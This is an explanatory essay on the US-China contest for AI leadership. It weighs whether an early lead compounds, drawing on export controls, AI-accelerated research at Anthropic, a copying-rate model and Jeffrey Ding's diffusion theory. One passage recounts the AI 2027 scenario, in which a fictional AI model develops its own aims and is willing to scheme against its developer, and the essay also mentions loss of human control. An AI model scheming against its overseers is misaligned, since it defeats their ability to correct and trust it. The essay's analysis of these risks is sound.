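# The geopolitical race for AI leadership in science, energy and security, and whether a lead lasts

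## The claim that AI leadership decides national power

The geopolitical race for AI leadership is the competition among states, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and use them to gain wealth, scientific discoveries and military strength. Leaders in both countries treat the race as a contest for national power. In its simplest form, their claim is that the country that leads in AI will lead in most other things too.

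### The technology and who builds it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one two years later. Developers train such a model by feeding it enormous quantities of text, images and code while a program adjusts its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Training the model and using it to produce answers both take compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them.

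Most leading US developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough compute can run or alter the model. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because a rival can use distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This copies some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Chips and data centres are much harder to copy than software, which is one reason Washington relies on export controls. These are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or access to them abroad. The main US controls on chips for China date from 2022.

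In late 2025, *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) reported that four US companies led on almost every assessment of general capability: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceX's AI division). Their main Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, whose best models trail the American ones by some months and often come with open weights. The gap in compute is wider. According to an article in Foreign Affairs, US firms have roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms have around ten percent. A "US lead" is in practice the lead of a few private companies whose interests may differ from the government's.

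### The claim in the words of those who act on it

In the foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the US policy document published that July, President Donald Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan's introduction, which Center for a New American Security researchers discussed in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), comes closer to explaining how AI leadership would produce national power. It states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits".

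Members of Congress make similar claims. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said at a Senate hearing in June 2026 that the leading nation would write the rules for global commerce and hold "the high ground in military power". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says Trump signed an executive order in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". In October, the president set up a task force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field.

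Chinese leaders make a similar claim. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the top decision-making body of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), that AI was a "strategic technology" at the head of a new scientific and industrial revolution. According to the official summary in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he said that to "win superiority in the field of AI" China would need, among other things, breakthroughs in basic theory, mastery of high-end chips and foundational software, and the use of AI to speed up research in every field.

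Six months later, China's party leadership wrote in the *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) that the country must "seize the strategic initiative" amid "fierce international competition". That passage concerns national development in general, but the five-year plan that grew out of the proposal mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The count is by Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comments on the plan. He also found striking similarities between the Chinese and American plans. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and spread, and favour open-source AI despite the safety risks. They differ most over the role of the state, since Washington mostly proposes to remove rules while Beijing plans to organise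 the supply of chips, computing power and data itself.

Xi uses different language with international audiences. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, listed AI alongside the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and said that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Xi (2026), in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that AI and the digital economy were the engines of innovation-driven growth. Neither passage mentions winning. This probably contradicts his domestic message less than it appears to, because a country short of advanced chips has every reason to recommend openness to others. In Shanghai, Xi also urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which seems to be a complaint about export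 controls.

The most careful American version of this claim comes from a commission that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, convened in October 2025. Its final report, *US leadership in the age of AI* (June 2026), describes AI as a technology that shapes productivity, national security and "the architecture of global power". But the commission considers a strategy devoted only to frontier models insufficient, ranks adoption as an equal priority, and warns that competitors are closing the gap faster than anticipated. The commissioners included people from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which stand to gain from the research money, power supply and faster adoption that the commission recommends. The council states that it kept control of the content and asks readers not to attribute the findings to any single commissioner. The companies'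 interest is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though it does not make the claim false.

### Three links

The claim combines three separate propositions. The first is that a country has a lead in AI models, meaning that a follower would need time to match what the leader can already do. The second is that the country achieves conversion, turning better models into output that matters to a state, such as discoveries, power plants, economic growth or military capability. The third is that this produces a durable advantage, which persists after rivals have had time and reason to respond. Each proposition can be false while the others are true.

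All three appear in the White House's own summary of the Action Plan. The summary states outright that America leads in data centre construction, computing hardware and models. It is more guarded about conversion, conceding that growth, jobs and scientific advances come from the uses of a technology. It also calls it imperative to turn the present advantage into "an enduring global alliance" and to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation, which suggests concern that the advantage will not last on its own.

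A lead in AI doesn't become national power if the AI stays in the laboratory or the country lacks something else it needs, such as electricity. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, writes in the DigiChina forum that state-run universities and institutes produce a much greater share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States. Their researchers have weak ties to the companies that could exploit the results. The American problem is energy capacity, which the White House admits has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. Both governments have programmes to turn AI into national power faster, including the Genesis Mission, a US effort to speed up science with AI, and China's AI Plus initiative, which promotes AI across the economy.

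A lead can also be real without lasting. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. It outdid earlier public models in mathematics and programming. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well on many of the same tests, and published the weights for anyone to use. In April 2025 Business Recorder reported that some experts thought China had narrowed the gap over the past year. But OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor to o1 before R1 came out, and Buchanan and Collins still judged American companies to be ahead at the end of the year. The United States kept its lead by making further advances, though o1's abilities stopped being exclusive within months. The value of such a lead depends on what the leader can do in those months that a rival cannot later undo or repeat.

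Rivals also respond in slower ways. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, sees the new five-year plan partly as a response to US export controls. In the DigiChina forum, she describes a national network that will pool computing power and send work to underused data centres, so that China gets more out of the chips it already has. The controls are meant to prolong the American lead, but they also give China a reason to learn to do without American hardware.

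### Why governments speak of a race

The Action Plan compares AI with the space race, which it says America won. *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan, 2026) draws the same parallel and calls technology the central front of the rivalry with China. Jake Sullivan was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, so the idea is not confined to one party. But the space race suggests that being first does not settle the outcome. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human in 1961, and the United States, which came second both times, landed on the Moon in 1969.

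Three arguments support the claim better than the analogy does. Military strength is relative, so a government that would otherwise settle for moderately good AI cannot do so if its rival has something better. Customers may also be hard to win back. The Atlantic Council commission points out that governments and companies around the world are now making long-term decisions about whose chips, models and software to build on. Finally, AI systems may take over the work of improving AI, and whoever reaches that point first might then widen their lead over everyone else.

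American AI companies encourage the last of these expectations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The writer Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a near-term thing" in February 2026, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted an equivalent within 12 to 24 months. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), first published in *Foreign Affairs*, observes that when senior officials describe AI leadership as a national priority, companies and investors expect favourable rules and take on more risk, which would mean that the race is partly a result of officials talking about one.

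The two countries may not be competing for the same thing. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's Politburo speech concluded that China thinks it can win the competition through adoption, without pursuing AGI. The evidence since then is mixed. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the new five-year plan contains a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to make China a global leader in AI and other technologies. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in the 2026 DigiChina forum that the plan also calls for China to "explore" the development of AGI, but alongside many aims that are more practical.

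### Three views of what a lead is worth

Some analysts argue that an early lead compounds, because developers with better models can use them to build still better ones and to earn money for more compute. They want governments to protect the lead with export controls and tight security at AI laboratories.

Others hold that rivals copy each advance within months, so a lead in models is worth little in itself. They argue that diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, public bodies and armed forces, decides national power.

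Critics of the race argue that it defeats its own purpose, because fear of the other side leads each country to skimp on AI safety. An accident, a war or the loss of human control over AI would harm the winner along with everyone else.

Much of this disagreement rests on facts that nobody knows yet, and Sullivan and Feldman sort it by three questions. How far will AI go: to superintelligence, or only to a "bounded and jagged" intelligence that is brilliant at some tasks, poor at others and hits limits for a while? Are breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? And is China racing for the frontier, or does it mean to imitate later and concentrate on use? Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds. In four of them superintelligence is within reach, and those four look very different from one another:

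| | China races for the frontier | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs are hard to copy | Something between an arms race and a space race. Washington might consider a new Manhattan Project and would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them. | The United States stands alone at the top, at least for a time, and can afford to slow down for safety. |
| Breakthroughs are easy to copy | Superintelligence proliferates. Defences against AI-enabled attacks matter more than containing China. | The United States has a brief head start. China turns American breakthroughs into cheap exports and robots. |

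In the other four worlds, AI stays bounded and the stakes are lower. For instance, if copying is hard and China races, Sullivan and Feldman foresee a grinding innovation race in which robotics and advanced manufacturing matter a good deal.

The belief that a lead compounds belongs in the top row of the table, and the prospect of superintelligence is the main reason to hold it. Segal explains in *The AI Balance of Power* why many people at the leading laboratories take that prospect seriously. They expect scaling laws to keep holding, so that performance improves at predictable rates as models, datasets and computing power grow. If that happens, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. The case for adoption belongs in the bottom row and in the worlds where AI stays bounded. The case against racing is harder to place, because it concerns what the contest does to both sides.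 Sullivan and Feldman treat that danger as something to manage in every world. For the most competitive world, they consider an agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit development while safety catches up. They judge that it would be fragile, because the two governments distrust each other, compliance is hard to verify and cheating would bring rewards.

The scheme lists energy, manufacturing and skilled people among the things a country will need in most of the eight worlds, but it has no separate axis for conversion. The three answers also depend partly on policy. Tighter export controls make copying harder, and Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, a China that had held back would start racing almost overnight.

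## The case that an early lead compounds into a lasting one

The belief that an early lead compounds rests mainly on the prospect that AI will do AI research. If it does, a few months could bring years of progress at the ordinary pace, so a lead of months might matter a great deal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the logic in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing more about rival projects than rival countries. He uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a superiority large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Whether the front-runner gets one depends largely on how far ahead it is of the next project and how long the takeoff lasts. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races, the gap between the front-runner and the next project was typically a few months to a few years. With a lead like that, an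 AI front-runner would probably finish a takeoff lasting days or weeks before any other project began one, but several projects would go through a takeoff lasting decades at the same time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this argument to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military superiority over Iraq in 1991. He harshly criticized security at the AI laboratories, because a rival that stole their key secrets would begin this period of rapid progress from nearly the same position.

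Amodei makes a similar military claim in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each working on strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research. He suggests that a fight between this country and a nation three years behind in AI could resemble World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. But three years is longer than the lead his own company considers attainable.

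### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes two possible worlds. In the first, Washington stops chip smuggling, ends Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in data centres abroad, curbs distillation and promotes exports of American AI. Anthropic estimates that US models would then be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, with the lead growing, so China would match that year's American advances only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models would trail by only a few months, and China would make up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply.

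Anthropic writes that it "may be possible to lock in" the longer lead if the United States acts soon. It argues, partly on political grounds, that a country with a commanding lead attracts allies and customers, who enlarge both the market for its AI and the coalition that sets the rules. It adds that researchers move to where the best models are. The company nevertheless expects a continuing contest with no finish line, on four fronts: model capability, domestic adoption, global distribution, and political stability during the economic transition. It ranks capability first but concedes that a country with slightly worse models could still win by using them better. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes that ranking.

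Anthropic sells frontier models, and much of what it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. But its technical argument doesn't depend on its motives, and others with less to gain make much the same argument.

### How a lead could feed itself

The argument starts with chips, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments. Developers cannot tell in advance which changes to a training method will help, so they test many on small models and use the successful ones in the next large model. The American advantage in chips is large and may be growing. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which the total computing performance of the chips Huawei produces is 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

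A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, so it tends to find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips. An algorithm that doubles efficiency is worth as much as a second set of data centres, so the advantages in chips and algorithms multiply. Anthropic uses this argument to answer the worry that scarcity will force Chinese laboratories to become more inventive. It writes that algorithmic improvement is "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it".

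Anthropic has not been consistent about whether chips or algorithms contribute more to AI progress. The May paper attributes most past gains to more compute. In December, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years, although compute was still perhaps the most important resource for research. If he is right, the chip advantage works largely by helping researchers find ideas, which are easier to steal than data centres.

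Next, the models begin to do the research. The most detailed account of this step is a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), *AI 2027*, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain competes with a fictional Chinese one called DeepCent. *AI 2027* measures AI's contribution with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 25 in August.

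In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese government spies and hackers steal the weights of an OpenBrain model in February 2027. DeepCent uses the stolen model but still falls behind, mainly because it has too little compute. In August it is two months behind, and its AI speeds up algorithmic progress only 10-fold. At a 25-fold speedup, two months bring about four years of progress at the ordinary pace, and the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink. The scenario is not a recommendation, since OpenBrain's most capable model develops its own aims and is willing to scheme against the company.

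Finally, better models bring in revenue that companies can spend on more compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have neither the revenue nor the capital to keep up.

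But a company that sells access to its best model makes its lead harder to protect, because rivals can use the model in their own research. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories do this with American models. The fictional company OpenBrain avoids the problem for a time by keeping its best models in-house and selling a weaker one. A real company that did the same would give up some of the revenue that is supposed to pay for the next round of chips.

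### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which published internal figures in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. Its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it added to its main codebase in May, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it is based on the number of lines, regardless of their quality.

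Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Claude is weaker at deciding what to do. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64 percent of cases. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher in only about 20 percent of cases.

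A company can get much faster at tasks like these without getting faster at building better models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the overall pace of model improvement at Anthropic. Its staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

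There is considerable uncertainty about how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks even a description of its methods could help rivals.

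If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, as estimated, individual researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays fixed, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra's final guess is about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

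Two critics explain Anthropic's acceleration differently. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers had become more productive would also give them more chips for experiments. After accounting for the extra chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models showed a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models such as o1, while Anthropic's came in late 2025. On this reading, both companies got the same one-off boost about a year apart, and coding agents had little to do with it.

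The second explanation would do more damage to the case for compounding, because a one-off boost that spreads from one company to the next narrows leads. A self-reinforcing boost could widen them, even if extra chips accounted for half of it. Public data can't yet distinguish the two. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have nevertheless moved their forecasts earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that METR's estimates put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

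Even if an acceleration at Anthropic were firmly established, it would be evidence about one company's growth rate, not about the gap between the United States and China. Chinese laboratories also use AI in their research. For the lead to widen, the leader's research has to speed up more than the follower's, and by enough to outpace copying.

### Copying against compounding

A small model makes that condition exact. It is an illustration and not a published result. Let capability mean effective compute, that is, training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The leader's capability grows at a rate gL per year. The follower's own work gives it a growth rate of gF, and copying closes the remaining gap at a rate s. If R is the leader's capability divided by the follower's, the growth rate of that ratio is

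R′/R = gL − gF − s(R − 1)

The last term grows with the gap, because a follower who is far behind has more to copy. The ratio therefore stops changing when it reaches

R = 1 + (gL − gF)/s

Suppose the growth rates differ by 0.5 a year. The ratio then settles at 1.5 if s is 1 and at 3 if s is 0.25. So a leader who does research faster than the follower every year ends up with a lead of constant size, unless s is zero, in which case the ratio grows forever.

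Leads are easier to picture in months. The follower stands where the leader stood ln(R)/gL years earlier. With invented growth rates of 1.5 a year for the leader and 1.0 for the follower's own work, the results are:

| Copying rate s, per year | Ratio at which the lead settles | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | about 3 months |
| 0.45 | 2.1 | about 6 months |
| 0.25 | 3 | about 9 months |
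| 0.14 | 4.6 | about 12 months |
| 0.026 | 20 | about 24 months |

With these numbers, stretching a lead from six months to twelve requires cutting the copying rate by more than two thirds, and stretching it to 24 months requires a cut of about 94 percent. Other growth rates would give other figures, but the pattern helps explain why Anthropic's plan for a long lead consists largely of measures against copying and chip smuggling. Unless something else extends the lead, the upper end of Anthropic's range looks very hard to reach.

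Measuring a lead in months can also mislead, because the lead in time can shrink while the gap in capability grows. If both growth rates double and s stays at 0.25, the ratio settles at 5 instead of 3, but the lead in time falls from about nine months to a little over six.

Advocates also expect growth to speed up as capability rises. Let each side's own growth rate be k·A^b, where A is its capability and b measures how strongly better AI speeds up research. If b is 0.2, every doubling of capability raises the growth rate by about 15 percent. When the two sides are nearly level, the leader pulls ahead at a rate of about k·b·A^b·(R − 1), where R is the ratio of its capability to the follower's, while copying narrows the gap at a rate of s(R − 1). A small lead therefore widens once k·b·A^b exceeds s.

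Since k·A^b is the growth rate, a small lead widens only when b times the growth rate exceeds the copying rate, s. With b at 0.2 and s at 0.25, the threshold is a growth rate of 1.25 a year. Once growth passes that threshold, a small lead that would previously have shrunk will widen instead, even if neither government changes its policy. So someone who holds the compounding view can accept that leads have been short so far and still expect the next one to last.

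### Diminishing returns and the supply of chips

The condition fails if research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. In the model, b is then zero or negative, and a small lead does not widen by itself. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, as Cotra notes, each new improvement takes more work to find than the last, while the human workforce grows only about as fast as before. AI's help therefore has to keep increasing just to hold progress at its new speed.

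Research could also reach a ceiling. Kokotajlo and colleagues give an example in which human researchers would exhaust the available improvements in five to ten years, while AIs working a hundred times as fast would do so in 18 to 37 days. The leader would then stall while the follower kept improving, so even a very fast takeoff could end in a tie. The outcome would depend on how high the ceiling was and what the leader had done in the meantime.

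Bottlenecks may slow AI progress before it reaches any ceiling. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI made four fifths of the work instantaneous and did not speed up the rest, the whole would go only five times as fast. The company says that human review of code has already become such a bottleneck. Compute for experiments is another. In the scenario *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, make algorithmic progress only four times as fast.

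Some researchers outside the companies doubt that anything unusual is happening. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told his followers that the big AI companies were jumping on a self-improvement "hype train", Scientific American reported. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, describes a potential feedback loop, but says that progress could slow down as well as speed up and that people still set research priorities.

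Those who expect a lead to compound reply that the slowdown has not appeared. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic argues that rare insights matter less than critics think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI already does much of that work.

Their reply about compute is stronger, because a shortage of chips hurts the follower more. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by ten and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of about 3.5. If compute also increases tenfold, progress speeds up tenfold. A laboratory with plenty of chips therefore gains far more from the same AI than one that is short of them.

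This reply preserves the case but makes it depend on chips, because the loop is no longer self-sustaining and runs only while the leader has far more compute than anyone else. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein calls the US advantage possibly "evanescent" because it rests mainly on access to compute and China is determined to close that gap. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips for years before the export controls began and its chipmakers are still far behind. That makes a compute advantage of several more years plausible. For the lead to compound, the advantage must last only until AI does most of the research, which Lifland and colleagues expect within about a year and sceptics don't expect at all.

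For an early lead to compound, rivals must be slow to copy or steal the leader's advances. In *AI 2027*, China takes less than two hours to steal a model that triples the pace of OpenBrain's research, though this isn't enough for China's DeepCent to catch up. The follower must also accept its position while the gap grows, and in the scenario it may not. By August 2027, hawks in Beijing are urging action against Taiwan, where a single company makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips.

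## The case that leads are copied and adoption decides

If rivals copy each advance within months, any lasting difference in power must come from diffusion, meaning how widely each country uses AI. Copying on this scale has happened before. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) cites an estimate that over 90 percent of productivity improvements in high-income countries came from knowledge that originated abroad.

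Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who wrote that essay, is the leading theorist of this view. He set it out in full in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a book about how past industrial revolutions changed the relative power of states.

### Why general-purpose technologies take decades

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy can use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. It is slow to raise productivity mostly because those further inventions have to come first. Ding points out in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that electricity raised productivity only once engineers had improved power generation, owners had reorganised their factories and manufacturers had invented products such as the washing machine. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, *China vs. USA* (2026), he says the boost to American productivity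 came four decades after the first dynamo.

The United States rose faster than Germany between 1870 and 1914, and Ding credits machine tools, which American firms adapted to almost every branch of industry to make interchangeable parts. Ding disputes the older theory that power goes to the country that dominates the newest industries. On that theory, Germany should have risen faster, because its chemists were the best in the world.

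In his account, a country needs a wide base of people with ordinary engineering skills for this. A few brilliant inventors are not enough, because thousands of ordinary firms need people who can make the invention work. He calls the schools and training systems that produce these people "skill infrastructure". It took the form of night lectures at mechanics' institutes in the first industrial revolution and computer science degrees in the third.

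### Japan and the computer

The book's most useful case for the present is Japan, which was expected to take the lead from the United States but never did. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other important new industries. By the early 1990s Japan's output per person had reached about 85 percent of the American level, and its total output 71 percent. If dominance of new industries decided which country leads, Japan should have overtaken the United States.

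Computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy than through Japan's. Japan never computerised its service industries deeply enough to raise national productivity. Ding measures skill in this case by the supply of software engineers, which American universities had increased by teaching computer science as a separate subject. Even in the United States, productivity gains came slowly. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the boom came only in the 1990s. A single rivalry proves little, so Ding also tests the link between software training and computerisation statistically across a larger group of countries.

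*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. The reviewers find his argument persuasive as history but raise several problems. One of them, David Kang, thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States for simpler reasons, because it had far fewer people and then spent thirty years avoiding economic reform. China has four times the American population, so it could match American output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's economy, at about 65 percent of America's, is still further behind than Japan's was at its peak. This shows that Japan was a serious challenger, but it doesn't rule out Kang's explanation, since Japan could have had too few people as well as too few programmers.

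Daniel Drezner complains that the theory works best in hindsight, because nobody can be sure beforehand which technologies will be general-purpose. That matters less for AI, which both sides of this debate already consider general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a harder problem by asking how to know in advance which institutions produce a wide base of skill. Ding concedes that he does not specify them. So a government can learn from the theory that it should train many engineers, but it can learn less about how to train them.

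### China's diffusion deficit

Ding says a country has a diffusion deficit when it is good at inventing technologies but bad at spreading them. His example is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. It produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States and by 1970 spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country. One comparison of nine fields ranked it first at pioneering innovations but last at adopting them across the economy, even though many Western observers thought it was becoming a technological giant. In 1969 the Central Intelligence Agency found no major branch of Soviet industry in which the average technology in use was as good as in the West. By the 1970s, Soviet productivity growth was slowing.

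Ding thinks China has the same weakness. To measure its supply of AI engineers, he counts universities that employ at least one researcher with at least one paper at a leading AI conference. He sets the bar low to find places that can train average engineers. He also notes that by 2020, fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business. Some obstacles come from the state, whose internet censorship and rules on where companies may store data have made it harder for small businesses to rent computing from foreign cloud services.

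Robots are the awkward exception. Ding lists them among the technologies that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt, but figures in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, point the other way:

| Measure | United States | China | Date of data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities that can train average AI engineers | 159 | 29 | 2020–21 | Foreign Policy Research Institute |
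| AI papers written jointly by university and company researchers | most in the world | less than half the US number | 2015–19 | Ding |
| Cloud adoption by firms | over 85% | less than half the US rate | 2018 | Ding |
| Factory robots in operation | 393,700 | 2,027,200 | 2024 | CSIS |

China has many more factory workers, so its advantage per worker is smaller than the fivefold difference in the table. Even so, most of the evidence for a deficit predates ChatGPT, and the table's newest row goes against it. Ding may well still be right about offices and small firms, but he needs newer data to show it.

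### Ding's reply to Anthropic

Two weeks after Anthropic published its two scenarios for 2028, Ding answered them in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company to a church and lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded, four of which relate to diffusion.

The first is that the contest will be decided within about two years. Ding recalls that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and asks why the date is now 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says he has heard throughout that such AI is two years away. The criticism is fair, but a forecast that has slipped can still come true, and Ding wrote months before METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

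The case for export controls depends on how soon AI transforms national power. If that happens within two years, slowing China down now is worth a great deal. If it takes ten years or more, it matters more that the controls also push China to do without American chips.

Anthropic also assumes that powerful AI will spread almost at once, writing that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies took far longer, and that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Both could be partly right, because a small team of hackers could use a new model within weeks of getting it, while the rest of the army and the economy took years to reorganise around it.

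The third assumption is that if Chinese models come close to American ones, China will win by adopting them faster. Ding responds by citing his work on the diffusion deficit and says that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He gives no year for that figure, and the similar comparison in his earlier essay is from 2018. But Anthropic bears at least part of the burden of proof, because its second scenario is as alarming as it sounds only if China is better at adoption.

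Last, Ding objects to having only two scenarios. He doubts that there are separate American and Chinese systems to choose between. The American start-up Perplexity, for instance, lets subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot. He also thinks it is a large leap to assume that repression will take hold around the world if China keeps pace in AI, and he compares this assumption to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy. He doesn't offer scenarios of his own, saying he would need more time. Sullivan and Feldman's eight possible worlds come close to what he is asking for, and a long American lead is decisive in only some of them.

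### AI Plus and China's several races

China's AI Plus initiative aims to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, research, education and government services. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. It is unclear how much a high penetration rate would prove, because a phone might count even if its owner never opens its AI assistant. In Drezner and colleagues' roundtable, the historian Victor Seow asks more generally what counts as successful uptake and by whose measure.

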